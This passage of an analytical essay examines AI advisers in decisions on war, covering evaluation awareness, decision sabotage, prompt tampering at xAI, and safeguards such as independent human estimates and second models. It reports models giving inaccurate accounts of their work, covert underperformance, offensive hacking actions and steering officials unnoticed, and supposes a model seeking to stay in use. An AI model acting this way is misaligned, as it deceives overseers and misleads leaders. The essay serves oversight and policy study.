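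The sentence was also unusually blunt. Chupilkin did not test subtler hints or an irrelevant sentence of the same length, so the experiment can't show which words had the effect. Even the version without the sentence doesn't show how a model would behave in a real war cabinet, because a prompt that lists five forecasts as "low" or "high" and asks for a score still looks like an exercise.

Still, this is a problem for anyone who wants to approve an adviser based on a test. Suppose a ministry rejected any model whose average willingness to start a war was above 10. A model that behaved like the average of this panel would pass if the examiners announced the purpose of the test and fail if they didn't.

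A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. In one of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that the environment contained clear evidence that it was real, and that the model's actions were consistent with knowing it was on the real internet. When staff altered the transcript to make this plainer, the model still took offensive actions. An adviser that treated a real crisis as a game might recommend moves suited to a game, and several models in the wargames were quick to use nuclear weapons. But the incident involved a hacking task, which is very different from advising a president.

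### What the developers have found

Developers can look for deception by comparing a model's account of its actions with a record of them. OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests of this kind, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. The model reportedly showed more deception than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short in staying within its authorisation and in telling users about its work.

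Advisers often make claims of this sort. A model might tell a defence minister that it has read all forty cables from an embassy when it has read twelve, and someone could catch this by checking a log. If it also tells him that a neighbouring country is bluffing, there is no log to check. The developers' finding therefore applies mostly to an adviser's reporting and much less to its estimates.

Nothing published ties GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports to a lasting aim, and they looked more like attempts to hide skipped work than part of a secret plan. Even so, a leader would be unwise to assume that a system that gives inaccurate reports would stop doing so when advising on war.

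The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, did go on sale. OpenAI said that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the company treats the model's own alignment as the main safeguard, with monitoring as an additional layer. That monitoring covers work in which customers' copies of the model use tools, and the model may answer a president's question without using any. In the system card, the document that sets out the model's risks, OpenAI acknowledged that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits what its alignment tests can show. Transformer quoted OpenAI's admission in the card that if the model covertly underperformed, the company would "likely be unable to catch it".

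Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which mainly assesses Claude Opus 4.6, has a section on "decision sabotage", in which a model serves its own interests by shaping the information that reaches important officials. Apart from use inside AI companies, Anthropic thought most of the risk came from use in governments. It expected that a model would need many interactions with officials and their staff to influence key decisions, and would have to avoid suspicion throughout.

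Anthropic gave several reasons for considering the danger small. It rated as strongest that its tests had found no consistent tendency in Claude to pursue hidden goals, although it had run only a few very light tests of how the model would behave in government work. It also tested Claude Gov, a version of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 for classified settings. Claude Gov cooperated more readily with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, but scored about the same on measures of deception and sabotage.

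A second reason, which Anthropic rated as moderate, was that governments adopt new technology cautiously. This has held up poorly, at least for Washington. By the time Anthropic published its assessment, Trump had reportedly already consulted Grok about Venezuela, and within weeks there were press reports that Central Command was using Claude in the war with Iran. Anthropic had also listed circumstances that would undermine its assessment, including credible evidence that a major government relied on such a system heavily enough for it to influence high-stakes decisions. The press reports don't quite amount to that, since none shows how much any commander relied on an answer, but they come close enough to raise the question.

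Monitoring was the weakest reason, because Anthropic sees much less of what happens in a government's systems than in its own. It expected officials to have a fairly good chance of noticing "clumsy or inexplicable recommendations". That is plausible for a clumsy model, but the better a model is at arguing, the less likely its bad recommendations are to look inexplicable. In early experiments, Anthropic tested whether models of the Claude 3 generation could steer people toward bad decisions without appearing suspicious. That is the right question for an adviser, but those models are now several generations old.

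In August 2026 Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). The rating covers far more than advice, and neither level is tied to a number. OpenAI was blunter, saying that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Companies have reasons to play down faults in their products, so these admissions deserve more weight than their reassurances.

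### The change to Grok's instructions

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to people on X. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (404 Media, 2025) reported that one of them had asked about a baseball player's statistics. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. A prompt here means the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any question.

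Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI reversed the change, promised more checks, and admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompts. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident that February. xAI has since published Grok's prompts, but it did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

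The public caught this steering quickly because it was badly done and the replies were on a public network. Anyone could see that South African politics had nothing to do with baseball. A prime minister's conversations with an AI adviser are private. If someone changed the adviser's instructions so that it played down the danger from one neighbour, the prime minister would see the effect only when he asked about that neighbour, and the answer would be on topic.

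Once people suspect steering, though, it is easier to prove than misalignment. An investigator can read an edited prompt and compare it with the previous day's version. xAI could give the time of the change almost to the minute, and could undo it the same day. A tendency left by training is spread across billions of numbers in the model, so there is no line to delete, and the company may have to retrain the model to remove it.

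The Grok case is less reassuring about steering by the people in charge. xAI could call the change unauthorized because it broke the company's rules. If an owner ordered a slant through the proper channels, reviewers would approve it, leaving no breach to discover. Intruders may also be harder to find than a careless employee. In its February report, Anthropic thought it unlikely that an adversary could plant hidden behavior in its models, but said its limited view of government use made it harder to be confident of catching such behavior.

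### Rereading, replaying and comparing

Defenders of AI advice can reply that it is easier to inspect than human advice. A chatbot's answer exists as text from the start, whereas historians know MacArthur's private words to Truman only through a memorandum. Investigators can also ask a model the same question again with one detail changed, such as the leader's apparent opinion or the name of the enemy. Chupilkin collected 320 judgments from each model in each condition, far more than anyone could have asked of MacArthur about China. This method shows which details change a model's answer without waiting for the outcome of a war.

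Replaying a leader's questions with details changed should be good at exposing sycophancy, because investigators would naturally vary what the leader seems to want. It would expose a self-interested aim only if they varied a detail relevant to that aim. If a model tended to keep itself in use, for example, they would need to vary whether headquarters planned to shut it down when the war ended, and they might not think of that.

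The written record also has gaps. It is still unclear whether a log of Trump's conversation with Grok survives. The model that gave the advice may be gone, because companies can change a commercial model without notice, as Chupilkin warns. A transcript doesn't show which reports the adviser left out, so a reader also has to know what was in the files. Investigators usually go through the records after a war, when the advice has already had its effect.

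Advisers could also be tested on past crises, of which historians have catalogued hundreds, more than the 172 that the calculation requires. But a model has probably been trained on the histories. Asked in 2026 whether China would enter the Korean War, it can recall the answer instead of estimating it, much as hindsight may have helped Claude's memo on Iran. Examiners can disguise the countries or choose obscure cases, but a model may still recognise a famous crisis under false names. Such tests can show whether an adviser reasons sensibly, but they reveal less about its aims, because advice about a war that is already over can't further them.

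Comparing models with each other takes far fewer questions. Suppose one model rates threats ten points higher than its rivals on average, and the gap varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points. By the same 5% and 80% standards as before, about 32 questions would be enough to detect the difference, without anyone having to know how events turned out. This is probably the best defence against steering by a single company, because other companies' models would not share the slant.

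But an unusual model isn't necessarily a bad one, and sometimes it would be right. In the benchmark of recommendations to named countries, nearly every pair of models differed in their leanings on escalation, so officials would still have to work out which differences mattered. Comparing models also misses any fault they share. Chupilkin's test sentence moved all 20 models in the same direction, so an examiner who used it on every candidate would have had no outlier to investigate.

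Comparing the adviser's advice with that of other models would be most useful during a crisis, but it is also hardest then, because the other models would need to see the same secret reports. A government planning a surprise attack might have cleared only one system to read them.

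## Ways to limit an adviser's influence

Tests and track records would probably miss a modest slant in an AI's advice, so much of the protection has to come from how a war cabinet takes that advice. Most of the proposed safeguards are long-standing staff practices applied to AI, and a government could adopt several of them without a law or a treaty.

### Human estimates first

A cabinet can have a few analysts who know the enemy write their own assessment, with a probability in it, and give it to the cabinet secretary before anyone opens the AI's. The ministers then read the two side by side. This works against automation bias and gives the leader a source that doesn't share the model's faults.

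Invented numbers illustrate how much adding analysts might help. In the earlier example, a leader thinks a neighbour is 30% likely to attack and strikes once the chance reaches 50%. Over 100 crises, a slanted AI adviser gives him 30 true warnings and 30 false ones, so he makes 30 needless strikes. Suppose he also has analysts who judge correctly three times in four, and he strikes only when both they and the AI warn of an attack. The analysts confirm 22.5 of the true warnings and 7.5 of the false ones. He makes 7.5 needless strikes and fails to prevent 7.5 attacks, for a total of 15 mistakes instead of 30. With the analysts alone he would have made 25. An adviser that knew how the analysts worked could adjust its warnings, but a leader who reasoned correctly would still average no more than 25 mistakes, because he could always ignore the AI.

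People may abandon an estimate even after writing it down. In the missile simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, participants judged for themselves first but usually changed their answer when the robot disagreed. The cabinet secretary should therefore accept additions to the analysts' paper but no changes to the original text. The AI shouldn't see the paper before it answers, since a sycophantic model would tend to agree with it.

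The safeguard fails if the analysts quietly use the same AI. The false report about the Chinese ship looked like an analyst's work, and a ministry under pressure could easily use AI to produce estimates that appear independent. The leader would then receive the same AI's opinion twice and believe that somebody had checked it.

Over some years the analysts may also lose the skill needed to estimate an enemy's intentions independently. Osonde Osoba, a contributor to Erskine's collection, treats deskilling as a counterpart to useful specialisation, which is reasonable for routine staff work but not for these estimates. Jenny Davis, a sociologist writing in the same collection, wants governments to keep training and testing senior officers and intelligence specialists and to put them at the centre of these decisions. She considers people with mainly technical skills an inadequate substitute.

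No staff rule helps if the leader asked a chatbot before the meeting began.

### Another model, and a person who disagrees

Staff could give the same documents and question to a second model from another developer and report where the answers differ. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson does something similar in her academic work. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), she says she doesn't use generative AI very much, but when an answer isn't easy to get, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. She compares this to asking several people from different academic backgrounds.

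In a war cabinet, consulting more than one model would be the best defence against a company, or an employee, that had skewed one of them. It would do much less about faults the models share. Sarah Logan, who studies intelligence analysis, points out in Erskine's collection that much of the text used to train language models comes from the internet and is mostly English, and that agencies can't easily inspect the data a vendor used. Two American models might therefore misread Pyongyang in the same way.

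A Chinese or French model would probably differ more, but an American government that showed it secret reports would be giving them to a foreign company. Bryson warns users in sensitive security settings to consider the risk of espionage. The models most likely to disagree usefully are therefore the riskiest to brief with secret material, though a cabinet could still ask them questions based on public material.

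A leader with several models can also ask each of them until one gives the answer he wants. Having someone else ask the question and report every answer would help.

In Erskine's collection, the public policy scholar Yee-Kuang Heng proposes that Australia's defence planners build a "challenge function" into their assessments, with people questioning analysis produced with AI, and make this routine well before any crisis. In a war cabinet, one official might receive the AI's assessment an hour early with orders to make the best case that it is wrong.

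Assigning people to argue against the prevailing view has a mixed record. Israel's military intelligence set up a unit to do this after the surprise attack of 1973, but Hamas still surprised the country in October 2023. In July 1965 George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against sending more troops to Vietnam. Lyndon Johnson listened to him at length but sent them anyway. Although Ball believed his own arguments, his colleagues had come to regard him as the resident devil's advocate, which made him easier to discount.

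An official whose job is to object every time is as easy to ignore as a hawk who always warns of an attack. The role probably works better if the official has to find a specific flaw, such as a missing report or a percentage with no evidence behind it. He would also need access to the files the AI used and would have to work without using the same AI.

### Estimates without recommendations

A government could let the AI give probabilities but not recommendations. This follows Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction between prediction and judgment. Leaders who get only an estimate have to weigh the decision themselves, and they can't claim afterwards that the AI recommended an attack.

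Erskine wants to protect the same sense of responsibility by other means. She would teach leaders that a system's outputs are "data-driven guesses", have designers build in reminders of its limits and avoid making it seem like a person, and have governments state that political and military leaders remain responsible. These measures are easy to adopt, but people can easily stop noticing them, as they do with on-screen warnings.

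The ban on recommendations does not prevent slanted estimates. The slanted adviser in the example of 100 crises only warned of attacks and never recommended a strike. The KGB's VRYAN program would also have complied with the ban, because it produced only a number. The ban would have removed one of the better parts of Claude's memo on Iran, its advice that the president consider alternatives to joining the attack. It is also hard to enforce, because a leader can ask any commercial chatbot what it would do in his place and get an answer.

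A stricter version would allow only estimates that events can soon confirm or refute. An American special forces unit in Afghanistan reportedly worked with contractors on a model called Raven Sentry, which forecast insurgent attacks between 2019 and 2021 with about 70% accuracy. The insurgents attacked so often that officers could quickly learn how far to trust it. Zala similarly proposes limiting the use of AI to decide from early-warning data whether an attack is coming, while letting it work out, for example, how to evade an attack already under way. Such limits would deny leaders help on questions with few precedents, where they most want it.

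### Trained go-betweens

Müller and colleagues would rely on better-trained integrators, who work between a system's developers and its users. They propose ten "pillars" for integrators' work, ranging from an initial discussion of the system's purpose to a plan for shutting it down in an emergency. They want compulsory induction training, minimum standards, regular discussions between integrators and the leaders who use the system, and clear rules about who is responsible for a failure. For example, if a model had received no reports from the northern front since Tuesday, a good integrator in a war cabinet would tell the ministers before they read the model's assessment that an attack from the north was unlikely.

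Müller and colleagues illustrate the need with the Japanese navy's codes in the Second World War. In 1942 American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway Island. They arranged a false broadcast that Midway was short of water, and then read a Japanese report that AF was short of water. Müller and colleagues blame users who had not learned to vary their codewords. This somewhat understates the weakness of the code, which the Americans had already partly broken, but the example does show how careless use can undermine a secure system.

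Müller and colleagues list most of the weaknesses themselves. A leader can overrule integrators or, if they are outside consultants, dismiss them, so they may keep quiet about problems. Developers of ordinary software test designs on thousands of users, but a system for heads of government has only a handful, and they leave office. Leaders may also not want the explanation, and a minister in a hurry will probably want the number without the caveats. When the US military tried out planning software in 2003, users kept asking for "one simple way" to enter a statement and avoided the richer method.

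Integrators would help most against error and misreading. They would help less against a misaligned system, because they can explain what data the model received but have no special insight into its aims. A leader can also bypass them by questioning a chatbot himself, as Trump did with Musk beside him.

### Records and the people who can use them

Raskin and Garcia's letter to Trump raised the legal question of whether exchanges with an AI must be kept as records, and the answer depends on the user. According to MeriTalk, the Presidential Records Act covers records that a president creates or receives in the course of official duties. A question about how a country would react to an American raid seems to fit, though that is the lawmakers' reading and not a court ruling. Government agencies follow separate guidance. FedScoop reports that the National Archives tells them to keep their AI exchanges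 as records if they rely on them in making decisions or conducting official business. That guidance would cover an exchange between a theater commander's staff and a model.

The word "rely" may leave a gap. A commander who read an answer and disregarded it might reasonably keep no record of it, but an investigator would need the answers the commander ignored as well as those he followed to judge how much the AI influenced him. A useful record would also include the model's version, its standing instructions and the documents it searched. Commercial chatbots are another difficulty, and the letter asked specifically about platforms outside the White House's record-keeping systems, as well as about logging and auditing.

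Records seldom stop a war that is about to start. They may make staff more careful, since people tend to phrase their questions better when they expect a historian or a committee to read them. They may equally lead a leader to use a private phone instead. Erskine and Davis point out that an organisation can easily document what a system produced and cite it as the reason for a decision, but can't audit the steps by which the system got there. A record that an AI estimated the risk at 4% might then serve as an excuse for the decision.

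Bryson doubts that monitoring can settle whether a president controls the machine or merely endorses its conclusions. She sees "no simple way to surveil for good use". She argues that the more important a person's decisions are, the more that person needs to be "immersed in a network that holds that power to account". She also wants leaders to say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. Chatbots make this harder, she notes, because the source a chatbot cites may not be the one that produced its answer, but people can still read the cited source and see whether it agrees with the answer.

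Bryson's view has the advantage of covering every cause of bad advice, because a foreign minister who can say no doesn't need to know whether the AI is mistaken, sycophantic or misaligned. She admires South Korea's efforts to hold its presidents to account, and events there show how fast a network can act. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly voted it down within hours, and the Constitutional Court later removed him from office.

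Yoon announced his decision on television, but a surprise attack stays secret until it begins. The only people who can object in time are the few who know about it, and the leader has usually chosen them. Congress learned about Trump's question to Grok from a magazine, nine months after the raid.

### Rules at home

The fullest set of proposals comes from the Australian National University, where Erskine assembled the work of more than twenty researchers in August 2025. Australia's Department of Defence paid for the project, and officials discussed draft recommendations at a one-day meeting in 2024, but neither obliges the government to adopt them.

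Several contributors want new institutions. The engineers Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams suggest an independent regulator to ensure that experts assess the risks of each system, and they point to nuclear safety as a starting point. Mitja Sienknecht would set up an oversight body of lawyers, ethicists, technologists and people from civil society to advise those who decide on war. Such a body could approve systems in peacetime, but a prime minister seems unlikely to invite its civil society members to discuss a secret strike.

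Official approval could also make leaders less careful. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and scholar, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval war colleges and found that they trusted AI more when regulators, especially international ones, oversaw it. That is sensible if the regulator can find the faults that matter. But a regulator who checked only data security and training manuals would miss a bias towards war, and officers might still trust the system more.

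The law scholar Ashley Deeks thinks a state that resorts to force because of an AI's error will probably have broken international law, unless the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable. This gives a government some reason to check the AI's advice against the original report, since a mistake looks less reasonable if nobody read it. However, few such cases would ever reach a court, and the standard of care is unsettled. Deeks wants governments to say publicly what they think the standard is. She also wants contracts that let a defence ministry see a model's training data, training process and known limits, which would be more immediately useful.

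Müller and colleagues also argue that AI systems for decisions on war should fall under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. Most governments would probably reply that an adviser, like a general's memo, is not a weapon. The United States never ratified the protocol.

U.S. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability, judgment and skills as the military adopts AI. Congress had not passed either by late November, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

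### What Washington, Beijing and the UN have agreed

International promises deal almost entirely with who makes decisions. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Neither statement mentions advice, so a president who ordered a launch on an AI model's recommendation would have kept the promise.

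ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former American arms control officials, presents the 2024 agreement as only a starting point. It raises a question the agreement did not address: whether AI decision support would reduce nuclear risk or make escalation faster and more opaque.

Trump and Xi nominally went further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two governments want a person involved before either launches a major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it sounds weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Any leader who reads an AI's advice and approves a plan is involved. Still, one shouldn't read too much into wording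 from an interview. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. The three leaders approved a declaration that promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and does not mention AI. Xinhua printed the full text in *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

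Specialists in both the United States and China have noticed the problem of vague wording. In September 2026 Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University urged the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they couldn't use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that he also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government had endorsed these ideas at the time, but Washington announced a channel with Beijing for AI incidents later that month, according to Axios. A hotline is one of the few international measures that could help with advice, because a leader could ask the other side about an AI's claim, though he would have to allow for a false answer.

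The UN General Assembly called in December 2025 for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, according to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, an article on Pravda.Ru, a Russian site that mostly relays other outlets' reporting. The article also describes a proposal to physically disconnect launch systems from any network that runs analytical AI, with human operators handling the data passing between them. This would stop an AI adviser from reaching the weapons directly, but the adviser could still persuade the person who controls them.

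### Delay, rivals and lost advice

A leader with ten minutes to respond to a missile warning has no time for sealed estimates or appointed critics, so any limit on an AI adviser has to be in place beforehand, such as a rule about what AI warning data may be used for. Most decisions on war allow more time. Truman took two days after the invasion of South Korea to commit air and naval forces, and Kennedy had six days between learning of the missiles in Cuba and announcing his blockade.

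Delay can also be risky. In Erskine's collection, Osoba describes a hypothetical case in which clumsy rules for AI slow a state's response so much that they weaken its ability to deter an attack. Renic argues for some deliberate slack, comparing tightly optimised decision-making to the supply chains that worked efficiently until conditions changed in the COVID-19 pandemic, and then failed. They are discussing different situations, and a government could respond quickly to incoming missiles but take its time when considering whether to start a war.

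Governments also worry about an adversary that accepts no such limits. This objection is weaker for advisers than for weapons, where the side that refuses to disarm gains an advantage. A cabinet that checks its advice makes fewer mistakes whatever its rival does, and a rival that trusts a slanted adviser mainly harms itself. The objection holds where speed decides the outcome, or if an enemy learns that the cabinet needs a day to agree on anything. A government can guard against the second risk by keeping its procedures secret. The human estimates, the second model and the critic all work without a treaty.

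The drawback that defenders of safeguards most often overlook is the loss of good advice. If the adviser in the example of 100 crises were honest and never wrong, a leader who followed it would make no mistakes. If he struck only when his analysts agreed, he would miss the 7.5 attacks that they failed to see coming. Waiting for the analysts to agree prevents 15 mistakes with a slanted adviser and causes 7.5 with a perfect one, so the rule is worth adopting only if he thinks the chance of a slant is more than one in three.

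That threshold is high, and it depends mostly on how accurate the analysts are. If they were right nine times in ten, the rule would prevent 24 mistakes with the slanted adviser and add three with the honest one, so it would be worth having if the chance of a slant were above 11%. If a government cuts its analysts because it has bought an AI adviser, distrusting the adviser later will lead to more mistakes than if it had kept them.
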